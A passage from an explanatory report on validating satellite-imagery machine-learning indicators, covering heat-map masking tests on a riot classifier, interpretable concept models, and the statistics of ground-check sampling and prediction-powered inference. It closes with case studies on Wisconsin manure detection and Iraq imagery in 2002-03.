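| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Riot sites flagged, out of 3,245 | Other sites flagged, out of 3,245 |
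|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 89.41% | 89.38% | 89.46% | 2,903 | 345 |
| Hot spots blacked out | 68.54% | 79.91% | 49.52% | 1,607 | 404 |

The model lost most of its confidence in about half of the riot images it had identified correctly, and its confidence in the other half did not change. Across all images, confidence fell by 0.25 on average, but hardly any image had a drop close to that. Nearly half showed no change, and many of the rest dropped by around 0.95.

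Warnke and Runfola tried thresholds in steps of 0.05 and chose 0.8 because the network missed half of the riot sites at that threshold. The recall of about 50% is therefore partly a result of the experiment's design. The small share of each image they had to cover to reach that recall is more informative.

The half of the images whose scores did not change under masking is hard to interpret. Warnke and Runfola suggest that the decisive features were larger than the mask, or lay in the arrangement of the neighbourhood, which Score-CAM can't isolate. The features may also have been repeated, since blacking out one of three similar streets leaves two. Or the confidence score may have hidden a real effect. If the raw number for "riot" exceeds the one for "no riot" by 8, the score is 0.9997. If the mask cuts that gap to 5, the score is still 0.993, which looks like no change.

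The study's main weakness is that it reports no control with random patches. Without one, nobody can tell how much of the fall came from removing important features and how much from putting a black shape into a satellite image. A network can react oddly to black shapes because nothing in its training resembled them. In an example from Klotz and colleagues, covering part of a field with a black rectangle raised a network's confidence in "agricultural land" from 0.90 to 0.99.

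Warnke and Runfola also found that masking hardly affected images correctly classified as "no riot". They infer that the network defaults to "no riot" and moves away from it only when it detects riot features. That may be so, but these images would also stay unchanged if black patches counted as evidence against a riot. In that case, though, masking should have reduced the false alarms. They rose slightly instead, so black does not simply push every image towards "no riot".

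The team could settle the matter with two simple checks. They could black out a random patch of the same size and shape in each image, and they could repeat the experiment with the average colour of the surroundings instead of black. If recall stayed near 89% with random patches, the heat maps would have highlighted something important.

### Differences between countries

The drop in accuracy from masking varied widely among the 24 countries. The largest was 30 percentage points, in Taiwan and the United Kingdom (where accuracy fell from 83.93% to 53.57%), and the smallest was 11, in Russia (from 78.03% to 66.67%). Each country had little more than a hundred test images, so chance probably explains part of the spread.

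The network's original accuracy does not predict how well Score-CAM explains it. In Iran, accuracy was 94% and fell by only 12 points when the areas Score-CAM highlighted were blacked out. Accuracy in Yemen and Peru started about as low as in Russia but fell by 20 and 17 points. Warnke and Runfola show one riot image from London and one from central Moscow in which the highlighted areas look alike and have a similar mix of land uses. Blacking out those areas changed the network's prediction for the London image but not for the Moscow one. A user in a new country would therefore have to repeat the masking test there before relying on the heat maps.

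### What the land-use comparison can show

In the regression described earlier, land use explained only about 10% of the variance. Warnke and Runfola then asked whether the hot areas had an unusual mix of land uses. For each image, they compared the share of each of the seven land-use classes in the hot area with its share in the whole square, and added up the absolute differences. The sum averaged 0.70. They tested this against 3.5, the midpoint of a scale they took to run from 0 to 7, and concluded that the hot areas were similar to their surroundings.

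The shares in each set add up to 1, so the sum of the differences can never exceed 2, and a test against 3.5 would return "similar" for any images. The average of 0.70 means that 35% of a typical hot area would have to change class to match the mix in its square, which is a fairly large difference.

Even that doesn't show that the hot areas are special, because almost any patch the size of two football pitches will differ from the square kilometre around it. A patch that small may contain one road and one type of housing. A comparison with random patches is again missing. Warnke and Runfola conclude that the network recognises visual patterns that land-use maps do not capture. The weak regression gives some support for this conclusion, but the similarity tests don't support it.

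### Where, but not what or why

One published heat map highlights a road junction but not similar-looking junctions in the same image. Blacking out that junction changed the model's answer from "riot" to "no riot", so something there affected the score. An analyst still doesn't know whether it was the road layout, the vehicles, a neighbouring roof or a patch of haze. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) repeats the common complaint that heat maps show "where the network looks, but not what it sees".

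If a ground check finds a bus station at the place a heat map highlights, that identifies the feature but doesn't explain why it matters to the network. Bus stations may draw protesters, or they may simply be common in the city centres where reporters work. The heat map is identical in both cases, but in the second the network has learned patterns of news coverage.

Heat maps are better for finding faults in a model than for confirming that it is sound. If the hot areas keep falling on cloud shadows or the edge of the image, a reviewer can tell that something is wrong without a theory of what causes riots.

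### How researchers test explanations

Nobody has the correct explanation of a network to compare a heat map with, so most researchers just judge whether the map looks sensible. Klotz and colleagues report that only 16 of the roughly 200 publications reviewed by Höhl and colleagues measured the quality of their explanations. Judging a map by eye is a poor test, as Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018. They replaced networks' trained weights with random numbers and found that some popular methods still drew nearly the same picture. Those pictures traced the outlines of objects in the image and revealed nothing about what the network had learned. Wang and colleagues report that Score-CAM passes this randomization check.

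Researchers now have several such tests. To test faithfulness, they remove the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the score falls accordingly, roughly as Warnke and Runfola did. To test robustness, they add slight noise that doesn't change the network's answer and check that the map stays much the same. To test localization, they compare the map with an outline that a person has drawn around the object. In randomization tests, they scramble the network's weights, as Adebayo did, and check that the map changes.

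Klotz and colleagues ran ten tests of this kind on five explanation methods, using three collections of satellite images labelled with land cover. They included a map of random numbers for comparison. The table gives one test from each of the four families, with scores averaged over the three collections. Higher scores are better. Occlusion, the simplest of the five methods, slides a black square across the image and records how far the model's score drops at each position.

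| | Faithfulness | Robustness | Localization | Randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Occlusion | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| LIME | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Random map | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| *Reliability of the test itself* | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

Grad-CAM did best overall, and Klotz and colleagues recommend it as a general starting point. LIME did worse than random numbers on two of the four tests and took about 29 seconds, compared with 0.12 for Grad-CAM.

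The last row shows how reliable the tests themselves were. A good test's result should stay the same after a trivial disturbance to the image or the network, but change after a disruptive one. The localization test did worst and hardly distinguishes real maps from random ones. When forest covers the whole image, every possible map lies inside the forest and gets a perfect score.

The robustness test was the most reliable, but a high score on it is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because a method that marked the centre of every image would score perfectly. Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable test need not be valid.

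They also found a more reliable way to run a faithfulness test. Removing the most important parts of the image first and filling the holes with black gave a reliability of 0.61. Filling the holes with the image's average value raised it to 0.64, and removing the least important parts first raised it further, to 0.75. The riot experiment used the first version, which was the least reliable.

Developers of a riot indicator can't use localization tests, because nobody can draw the correct outline of a "riot-prone" area. They could run the other three kinds of test, which need no outline, but they would have to test Score-CAM themselves, since Klotz and colleagues tested neither it nor SHAP. A pass would show that the heat map describes the network accurately, but not whether the network's cue has anything to do with riots.

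### Models with readable steps

An interpretable model avoids the need to guess what a hot spot contains. One approach is to detect nameable objects, count them, and predict from the counts. Kumar Ayush, Burak Uzkent and colleagues did this in 2020 to predict poverty in Uganda, using a detector for trucks, buildings and other objects in sharp satellite images. The counts explained about 54% of the variation in spending between villages, roughly a third more than earlier, less interpretable models. Someone who doubts a village's estimate can open the image and count the trucks, or accept the count and use other evidence to dispute that trucks indicate wealth.

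A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, which can be objects or descriptions such as "markings and lanes for traffic", and then calculates the class from those scores alone. Bénard and colleagues get the concept scores from a vision-language model, which measures how closely an image matches each phrase, so nobody has to label images by hand. They then fit many small decision trees to the scores and break the result down into one curve per concept. The curve for "markings and lanes for traffic" shows how much a given score contributes to predicting "highway".

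They tried this on objects that an ordinary, opaque detector had found in overhead images and classed as vehicles, aircraft or boats. The table shows how often the readable model chose the same class as the detector, with each class weighted equally.

| Concepts used per class | Standard linear version | Bénard and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 48% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 90% |
| 10 | 88% | 93% |

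These figures measure agreement with the detector, so where the detector is wrong, a faithful copy is wrong too. The readable model also takes over only after the detector has found an object, so it does not explain how the object was found. Its reasons can still help a reader predict errors. For one car only a few pixels long, the two main concepts in favour of "vehicle" were the surrounding road and a "white blurry shape on darker background", which suggests that a dark car parked in a field might not be recognised as a vehicle.

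### What readability costs

On EuroSAT, the collection of Sentinel-2 images that Ishikawa and colleagues used, the concept model classified 86% of images correctly with five concepts per class and 90% with ten. Ishikawa's small opaque network got 95.7%. The two studies used different test images and averaged the classes differently, so the gap of about six points is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by using the concept model.

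*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes such a loss as common. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that it occurs because the model can't use anything in the image that the concepts leave out. The Ugandan counts show that the loss isn't inevitable, at least when the chosen objects suit the question.

A concept model that loses no accuracy may be relying on information other than its named concepts. Its concept scores are decimals, which can carry this extra information, a problem researchers call concept leakage (unrelated to spatial leakage). *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examined models that identify bird species in photographs. Classifiers that received only the true concepts, such as beak shape, reached about 37% accuracy, yet published concept models typically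 report over 70%. Much of the published models' accuracy must have come from something other than the named concepts.

The same absurdities occur with satellite images. In the standard linear version on EuroSAT, a higher score for "streetlights and road signs" made "Sea & Lake" more likely. Bénard and colleagues added decoys, which are irrelevant concepts built from noise and the scores of real concepts. With five concepts per class on EuroSAT, half the concepts the linear version selected were decoys, while their own version selected no decoys. They concede that their version can still be affected when a concept score carries hidden information about the class.

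*Aperture* (2026) removes the training stage. It uses a general-purpose image-and-text model to check whether each concept is present, at a scale suited to the concept's physical size. This could help in countries with few labels, but someone still has to write down which concepts indicate which class. That is easy for a port, but the list for a riot-prone neighbourhood would consist of people's beliefs about riots, many of which come from the same news coverage as the labels.

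### Features that nobody chose in advance

If nobody can write the list beforehand, software may be able to extract one from a model that has already learned a great deal about the Earth's surface. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) tried this on two large pretrained models, AlphaEarth and Tessera, in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. AlphaEarth, from Google, condenses a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel. Developers can use these numbers to build a crop map or a poverty map with few labels, but each number mixes many concepts. A typical number was related to 12 of the 20 groups of concepts the team checked, among them water and cropland.

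A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites the 64 numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a much longer list, here about 16 out of 1,024 for each pixel. Because so few patterns can be active at once, each should represent one thing a person could name.

In one version for AlphaEarth, 88% of the patterns in use were related to at most one group of concepts, but only 8% were related to exactly one and the other 80% to none. When the team repeated the analysis with random patterns, 89% were related to at most one group. The high share, which had suggested that the method worked, came from using few patterns at a time, whatever the patterns were. The control with random patterns changed the conclusion here, and the riot study lacks a control of this kind.

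The learned patterns described AlphaEarth's numbers well, leaving 2.7% of the variation unexplained, compared with 22% for the random patterns. However, the learned patterns may not mean anything to a reader.

Some of the unmatched patterns might be real distinctions that no map yet shows. Three that respond to woody vegetation were active mainly in tropical rainforest, hot semi-arid and cold northern climates, so they might separate kinds of vegetation or just parts of the world. Only field data could show which, because when the team divided forest areas into compact regions at random, those regions matched climate and vegetation maps about as well as the patterns did.

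Benson and colleagues also used the patterns to measure how unfamiliar a new place is, as in the area-of-applicability method. When predicting tree height from AlphaEarth's numbers, this measure ranked the errors better in 77 of 88 tests, but random patterns helped just as much. It didn't help when predicting elevation. They consider neither use reliable enough for practice. They also mention parallel work by Young and Keshav, who fit a separate autoencoder to each region and follow disturbances such as fires over time. That is closer to what an analyst of instability would want, though a pattern that marks burning wouldn't show who lit the fire.

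### Reasons or results

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, developers should build readable models from the start instead of explaining opaque ones. An explanation that always matched the model would be as complicated as the model. A simpler explanation must be wrong for some cases, and the user can't tell which.

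She also denies that a readable model has to be less accurate. Taskin and colleagues treat this trade-off as generally accepted and say that it leads most researchers to explain opaque models instead of building transparent ones. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that most people never try to build a readable model, and that it is unclear whether an opaque one is ever necessary for a high-stakes decision. One of its examples is the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. By Rudin's account, the model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars.

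The opposing case comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and why lithium steadies mood is still uncertain. Trials showed that the drugs helped, which was enough to justify using them. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much of the breast as possible because they believed this would stop cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. On this view, models should be judged by careful testing against the alternatives, and choosing a less accurate one because it is easier to understand leads to avoidable deaths.

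In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) answer the charge that choosing an interpretable system over a more accurate opaque one is a "lethal prejudice". They argue that clinicians may prefer the interpretable system and that designers have reason to take that into account. This seems right as far as it goes, since an accurate system can't save anyone if nobody acts on its output.

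A well-known pneumonia model illustrates the disagreement. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die, which was true in the data because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Someone on Rudin's side would say a doctor can spot this in a readable model and correct it. Someone who disagrees would say the prediction was accurate for patients who get the usual care, and the mistake would be using it to decide who needs care.

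Doctors could spot the problem because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about riot-prone neighbourhoods, so if a readable model relied on open squares near stadiums, an expert could neither confirm nor reject the cue. Readability would still be useful for exposing obviously irrelevant cues, such as haze or the type of satellite. But it can't show whether a plausible cue is valid, so a ministry that follows Rudin would have little basis for a high-stakes decision even with a readable riot model.

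By the medical argument, a missing explanation is acceptable only where someone has tested the result properly. The evidence for aspirin came from patients whose outcomes doctors could observe. The riot network, with its news-based labels and repeated neighbourhoods, has had no such test, so the argument does not justify using it unexplained. A map of abandoned fields is much easier to test because people can visit a sample of the fields. If the map proves accurate there, a user can reasonably accept that nobody understands the network behind it.

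Choosing a readable model may also sacrifice less accuracy than it first seemed. The simple land-use model's estimated accuracy is about 63%, far below the network's 89%, but the network reached only 65% when each neighbourhood appeared once. The comparison is rough because repeated neighbourhoods may also have inflated the 63% estimate, and the network that scored 65% was trained on far fewer images. On these figures, the opaque network's advantage in new neighbourhoods is about two percentage points, a difference small enough to arise by chance in a test of 436 squares.

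## How ground checks are designed and used to correct a map

Someone who visits a field that a model has marked as abandoned can usually establish whether it really is, which none of the explanation methods can do. Several organisations that work on conflict have proposed building such checks into the system. In *Preventing climate-change related conflict*, a policy brief from the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, Hirblinger (2026) calls machine-learning conflict forecasts "black box" models and concludes that "local expertise currently remains crucial" for gathering and analysing warning data. He wants local people to have the raw data and the models so that they can compare the predictions with what they already know. XCEPT, a UK-funded research programme on conflict, recommends interviews and surveys on the ground for "calibration, framing and sense checking of remote methods".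 Kim and Boulanin (2023), writing for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, urge researchers who use AI to study climate and security to stay in close contact with affected communities.

Neither Hirblinger nor XCEPT sets out how many places to visit or how to choose them, and a badly chosen set of visits can mislead as easily as the map. UN agencies face the same question. UNOSAT, the UN's satellite centre, used an image taken in April 2025 to map 27 damaged and 170 potentially damaged structures in part of Monywa, in Myanmar. MIMU's *Satellite-detected Damage in part of Monywa Township* repeats the centre's caution that the analysis has "not yet been validated in the field" and its request for feedback. Feedback comes only from people who have internet access and a reason to write, so it can correct the map's record of individual buildings but can't be used to estimate an error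 rate.

In June 2026 the UN Development Programme released two AI-assisted damage maps of Lebanon. UNDP's *Building-Level Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that UNDP verified the map of Beirut and Mount Lebanon in the field with Lebanon's national research council. That map shows 146 destroyed and 264 damaged buildings, according to L'Orient Today's *Key takeaways from the UN study on Israeli destruction in Beirut*. The map of the south shows far more destruction, with 11,095 destroyed buildings according to UNDP's *Rapid damage assessment estimates over USD 1.38 Billion in building damage* (2026), but UNDP checked it only visually from the office, not on the ground.

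Researchers have also been moving away from ground checks. *Remote sensing analysis for documenting human rights violations* (Edler, Glasze and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 case studies of armed conflict published between 2006 and 2023. Until about 2013, most teams used satellite images to check reports from people at the scene. From 2014, as more academics entered the field, teams more often checked one set of remote data against another.

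### Testing an output that nobody understands

The main argument for ground checks is that an inspector doesn't have to understand the model. She compares the field with the model's output. She doesn't need the supplier's permission either, since the finished map is enough. Ground checks therefore avoid both the complexity and much of the secrecy described earlier.

People who live nearby can also explain what a spectral signature means. XCEPT describes a case from the war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia. In February 2021, satellite images of the village of Adi Chilo showed burned vehicles, houses and food stores, which looked at first like battle damage. Investigators from the research organisation Vigil Monitor noticed that the houses had burned from the inside, with no scorched ground between them. They combined images from several dates with witness testimony and media reports, and concluded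 that someone had ambushed a military convoy on 9 February and that the security forces had apparently burned civilians' homes in retaliation the next day.

The first half of the argument is sound, but it applies only to present-state indicators, and ground checks give an error rate without explaining the errors. If the meaning of bare ground changes next season, last season's error rate will be out of date. An agency that doesn't know why the model was right can't anticipate that change, so it has to keep doing ground checks.

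Local people don't all know the same things or want the same outcome, so their accounts can mislead a ground check. XCEPT's *Understanding conflict through satellite imagery* says that images can't replace conversations with those affected, but warns that security and cost restrict fieldwork and that elites tend to be the loudest voices. A landowner who fears losing his title has a reason to call an abandoned field fallow, and a village head who hopes for aid has a reason to call a fallow field abandoned. Checkers can limit these errors by recording what they see separately from what people tell them.

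### Defining "abandoned" so that two people can check it

Ground checks should test claims that an inspector can verify at the roadside, such as "Nobody has planted, ploughed or harvested this hectare since spring 2024, though someone farmed it in 2023." This specifies the place, the period and the signs to look for, whereas "This district is unstable" is too vague to verify. The form should also allow "can't tell", or inspectors will guess.

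NASA Harvest's *Satellite Data Reveals Where Ukrainian Farmland Has Been Abandoned and Reclaimed* gives an example of such rules. The researchers followed the same locations from 2021 to 2024 and called a field cultivated if it showed crop growth and a harvest. They classed a field without a harvest as fallow if they found signs of continued management, such as tillage or weed control, and as abandoned if they didn't. Image analysts applied these rules at a desk, but an inspector could also use them during a field visit.

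A ground-check form should ask whether a field is abandoned and why in separate questions, because the map doesn't show the cause. If the form asks only "Is this field abandoned because of the conflict?", a "no" could mean that the model misclassified the field, or that the model was right and the analyst was wrong about the reason.

### Which places to visit

Visiting only the places the model has flagged measures precision, but not how many abandoned fields the model missed. Visiting places at random across the whole map would cover both flagged and unflagged places, but if the model flags one cell in ten, 100 visits will include only about ten flagged cells, too few to measure precision well.

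The usual solution is stratified random sampling. The analyst divides the map's cells into groups called strata, here flagged and unflagged cells, and draws a random sample from each. In *Good practices for estimating area and assessing accuracy of land change*, Olofsson, Foody and colleagues (2014) recommend using the map's own classes as strata. They suggest taking 50 to 100 samples from each rare class and dividing the rest among the common classes in proportion to their area. They also warn against measuring a class's area by counting its pixels on the map, since the count includes the map's errors.

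In a random sample, a computer draws the cells from a complete list and the inspector goes to those cells. If she replaces a cell at the end of a bad track with a similar-looking one beside the road, the sample begins to overrepresent roadsides. A cell she can't reach should stay in the sample, marked as unvisited, because dropping it would hide how much of the sample is missing.

Checking several cells in each village reduces travel. This is legitimate if the computer also chooses the villages, but each visit provides less information the more alike neighbouring fields are. The number ρ measures this likeness and is 0 if the fields are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With m cells per village, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For five cells in each of ten villages and a ρ of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the 50 visits provide about as much information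 as 17 scattered ones.

### Blind checkers, matching dates and second opinions

Checkers shouldn't know which cells the model has flagged. Someone who drives two hours to see an "abandoned" field will tend to find neglect there, while someone who dislikes the project will tend to find signs of life. The organiser can prevent this by handing out a list of coordinates that mixes flagged and unflagged cells and leaves out the model's scores. This is another reason to visit unflagged cells.

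The visit must also take place close to the date of the image. An inspector who arrives in June to check a February image may find a growing crop where the satellite recorded bare soil, even though both observations are correct. If she can't go promptly, she can look for lasting traces, such as stubble or old furrows, and ask what the field was like in February. She should mark the answer as a recollection.

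Two people should judge at least some of the cells independently and write down their answers before they talk. This matters more when the question is less clear. Rothbacher, Rodolfa and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Environmental Protection*, cite a study of paired health inspectors who disagreed 60% of the time after carrying out the same inspection. A third person can settle disputed cells, but the original disagreements should stay in the record because they show how reliable the final labels are.

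Percentages make agreement look better than it is when the condition is rare. Suppose two observers each call two of 50 cells abandoned but have only one of those cells in common. They agree on 48 cells, or 96%. But two people who each picked two cells at random would agree on about 92% anyway. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

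κ = (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923) ≈ 0.48

So the observers achieved only about half of the possible improvement over guessing.

### From 100 visits to a corrected total

On a hypothetical map of 10,000 farmland cells, a model has flagged 1,000 as abandoned. Inspectors visit 50 flagged and 50 unflagged cells, chosen at random.

| | Cells on the map | Visited | Found abandoned | Share | Estimated abandoned cells |
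|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 50 | 35 | 70% | 700 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 50 | 2 | 4% | 360 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 37 | | 1,060 |

Each group counts according to its size on the map. Somebody who pooled the visits would see 37 abandoned cells in 100 and put the total at 3,700, more than three times too high, because half the visits went to a group that makes up a tenth of the map. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of flagged and unflagged cells, n₁ and n₂ the visits to each, and p₁ and p₂ the shares found abandoned. The estimated total is

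T = N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ = 1,000 × 0.70 + 9,000 × 0.04 = 1,060

Its standard error, the typical amount by which such an estimate misses because of the luck of the draw, is

SE = √[N₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/(n₁ − 1) + N₂²p₂(1 − p₂)/(n₂ − 1)] = √(4,286 + 63,478) ≈ 260

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin, so the corrected total is 1,060 cells, plus or minus about 510. Precision is 70%, and recall is 700 of 1,060, or about 66%.

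Unflagged cells account for 94% of the variance under the last square root, although inspectors found only two abandoned cells among them. Each of those two represents 180 cells (9,000 divided by 50), so if a second observer judged one of them to be fallow, the estimated total would drop from 1,060 to 880. The next table shows the margin for other numbers of visits, assuming that inspectors found the same shares of abandoned cells.

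| Visits to flagged cells | Visits to unflagged cells | Margin on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | ±510 |
| 21 | 79 | ±440 |
| 500 | 50 | ±495 |
| 50 | 500 | ±200 |

Another 450 visits to flagged cells would hardly improve the estimate of the total. An agency that visits only flagged cells could do so for years and still not know how many abandoned fields there are.

Only two of the 50 unflagged cells visited were abandoned, so even the ±510 is rough. A more exact calculation puts the abandoned share of unflagged cells between about 0.5% and 14%, or roughly 45 to 1,230 missed cells. Recall could therefore be anywhere from about 36% to 94%. These 100 visits are enough to show that the map's total is roughly right, but not enough to show whether the model finds most of the abandoned land.

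The model's count of 1,000 was close to the corrected 1,060 only because two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. About 300 flagged cells were in use, and about 360 abandoned cells were not flagged. The correction fixes the total but not the individual cells, so a ministry sending aid to flagged fields would still send it to the wrong place about three times in ten. To improve the map, the developers could retrain the model on the visited cells, but they would then need new visits to test it.

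### When inspectors find no errors

If the inspectors had found nothing in the 50 unflagged cells, p₂ would be zero, the second term of the formula would disappear, and the margin would shrink to about 130. That margin would be misleadingly narrow, because finding nothing in 50 cells does not prove that the model missed nothing elsewhere.

If the true share of abandoned cells among the unflagged ones is p, the chance that n random visits all miss them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of about 3/n. After 50 visits that find no abandoned cells, up to 6% of the unflagged cells, or 540 cells, could still be abandoned. Lowering that limit to 1%, or 90 cells, would take about 300 visits with no finds.

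The same rule applies to a supplier who says that inspectors checked 20 alarms and all were correct. Up to 15% of the alarms could still be false, and that assumes the supplier didn't choose the 20.

### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers have recently taken up the same kind of correction under the name prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from the average prediction over the whole population and add the average error found in a small sample with known answers:

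corrected average = average prediction + average of (truth − prediction)

On the invented map, the average prediction is 0.10, because the model flagged a tenth of the cells. The error is −1 for a false alarm, +1 for a missed cell and 0 for a correct prediction. It averages −0.30 among the flagged cells and +0.04 among the unflagged ones. Weighting these averages by group size gives an overall average error of 0.1 × (−0.30) + 0.9 × 0.04 = +0.006. Adding this to the average prediction gives a corrected share of 0.106, or 1,060 cells, as before.

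The weights are essential. Applying the simple formula to the 100 visits as if they were a random sample of the map would give an average error of (−15 + 2)/100 = −0.13 and a corrected total of −300 abandoned cells.

*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge the connection and extend the method to medians and regressions, among other things. The older literature is still very useful here, for example for its rules on dividing a limited number of visits among strata.

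*Direct domain estimation via regression-tree-assisted estimators in the production of official statistics* (2026) explains that the correction is unbiased however bad the model is, provided that the sample was not used to make the predictions. A better model makes the margin smaller. If inspectors visited 100 cells at random without using the invented map, the margin on the total would be about 610. Adding the map's predictions to the same visits would cut it to about 510, the same reduction as roughly 44 extra visits would give. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on deforestation in the Amazon, where the known answers came largely from field visits. They needed 21 labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without the predictions. A very poor map can widen the margin, so a later version of the method, PPI++, multiplies the predictions by a factor that moves towards zero when they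 are of little use.

The guarantee depends on how inspectors chose the places. Shirota (2026), in *Conditional validity of prediction-powered inference for spatially dependent finite populations*, notes that the weighted correction remains unbiased even if the map's errors cluster in one area, as long as the analyst knows each place's chance of selection. If inspectors went where the roads were good and nobody knows the selection chances, statistical adjustments can leave an error that the standard error doesn't reflect. *Regression coefficient estimation from remote sensing maps* (2024) recommends that producers of such maps set aside a random sample of ground truth.

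A correction for a whole country can also fail when officials compare parts of it, a problem Mozer describes for medical and educational trials. For example, a model might flag 12% of farmland in a northern province and 8% in a southern province of equal size, when the true figures are 9% and 11%. The errors cancel out nationally, so the national correction is zero and the north still seems worse off. More visits won't help unless the analyst calculates a separate correction for each province. Officials who use an indicator to rank districts therefore need enough visits in every district they rank.

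### Manure on snow in Wisconsin

Rothbacher and colleagues trained a network to find dark patches of manure in Planet satellite images with 3-metre pixels, and ran it on the land around known large livestock farms in Wisconsin. These farms are normally not allowed to spread manure on frozen or snow-covered ground in February and March, because meltwater washes it into streams. During those months in 2023, people went out to check the model's detections while a government agency decided what to do about them.

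Two organisations checked the results separately. The Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, sent 15 volunteers to detections near their homes, starting with those with the highest confidence scores. The state's Department of Natural Resources received detections with scores above 0.5 on fields where large farms have permission to spread manure at other times of year. Its central office looked at the images and discarded the obvious mistakes, then regional specialists visited the remaining sites or contacted the farms.

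| | Advocacy group | State agency |
|---|---|---|
| Detections received | 536 | 533 |
| Followed up | 383 | 123 |
| Field visible from a public road | 284 | not applicable |
| Manure confirmed | 93 | 64 |

Of the fields that volunteers could see, 33% had manure on them. Counting the fields they couldn't see as false alarms would lower that to 24%, so the rate depends on how a team records "can't tell". The model's scores ranked the detections well but were far too high. Both organisations confirmed only about 35% of detections scored above 0.8 and fewer than 10% of those scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Hedges, trees and corn stubble caused many of the false alarms.

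Some of the fieldwork was done very well. Volunteers made 90% of their visits within a day of receiving a detection, before snow or a thaw could change the evidence. When volunteers struggled to find fields on washed-out winter images in areas with poor phone reception, the researchers added a north arrow, a road map and a summer photograph. The work took 175 hours and about 4,300 miles of driving, or roughly 27 minutes and 11 miles per follow-up.

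The volunteers knew the model's answer, because each received an image with a box around the suspected manure. The agency's confirmation rates were similar, which suggests that the volunteers' ties to an advocacy group did not often lead them to see manure where there was none. The two organisations followed up only five of the same detections, and they agreed on four. At the fifth, the agency confirmed manure where the volunteer had found a field covered in snow.

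As expected from the worked example, the trial's largest gap is that nobody visited a random sample of unflagged fields, so the model's recall is unknown. Volunteers happened to notice 34 other cases of spreading while driving around. Thirteen of these were inside the search area and the model had missed them, but the researchers could find only one of the 13 in the available images, partly because some images were missing or of poor quality.

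The gap also affects one of the study's main results, that the model was 77 times more predictive than random selection. This figure compares 64 confirmed cases in 533 detections with 64 cases in all 40,995 images. The 64 cancels out, leaving 40,995 divided by 533, which is 77 regardless of how good the model was. To measure the model's advantage, the team would have needed to find out how much manure was in the images it set aside.

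The officials mainly wanted to find violations, but only 11 of their 64 confirmed cases of manure spreading broke the rules. In 27 cases, farms had spread the manure before 1 February, when it was still legal, and in 23 it came from smaller farms that the ban doesn't cover. The other three were legal for different reasons. One specialist who found solid manure on a field used local knowledge to rule out the only large farm nearby as the source, because he knew it produced liquid manure.

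The researchers also checked some of what the specialists had been told by looking up older satellite images for the 27 cases reported as spread before February. The images supported the reported date in 18 cases, pointed to February in five and were inconclusive in four. They therefore revealed some probable mistakes in the ground truth, which had itself been used to find mistakes in the map.

Complaints from the public normally bring the agency one or two violations a year, so 11 was a large increase. But its staff doubted that the system was worth adopting unless it could separate legal from illegal spreading. They valued the conversations it had started with farmers and suggested repeating the exercise every three to five years. The advocacy group, which wanted to document all winter spreading, was much more enthusiastic about the model. A government that buys an abandonment map to find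 people displaced by war could likewise get accurate detections of abandonment that don't help it find those people.

### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

Human analysts working without machine learning made a similar kind of error when they interpreted satellite images before the invasion of Iraq. In October 2002 a US National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgement of the country's intelligence agencies, concluded that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. The presidential commission that investigated the failure, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that this judgement had relied too heavily on tanker trucks seen in satellite images. Iraq had used trucks of that type to move chemical weapons in the 1980s, so analysts treated them as a sign of chemical weapons in 2002.

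Shortly before Colin Powell's speech to the Security Council, the State Department's intelligence bureau warned that the "decontamination vehicles" in his draft were water trucks, which could be there for legitimate reasons such as fire safety. The Senate intelligence committee published the warning in 2004. Edler and colleagues cite the historian Andrew Herscher's view that the Bush administration read into the images what it most feared.

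The commission also found that analysts had reported growing activity at suspected chemical sites without realising that satellites were photographing those sites more often. More pictures of a depot will show more trucks even if the traffic stays the same. An automated indicator can go wrong in the same way if it counts detections without dividing by the number of usable images.

Inspectors tested some of these readings on site. On 7 March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council that his teams had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites. They had found no sign of renewed nuclear activity in the buildings that satellite images had correctly shown as new or rebuilt since 1998. The inference about the purpose of the construction was wrong.

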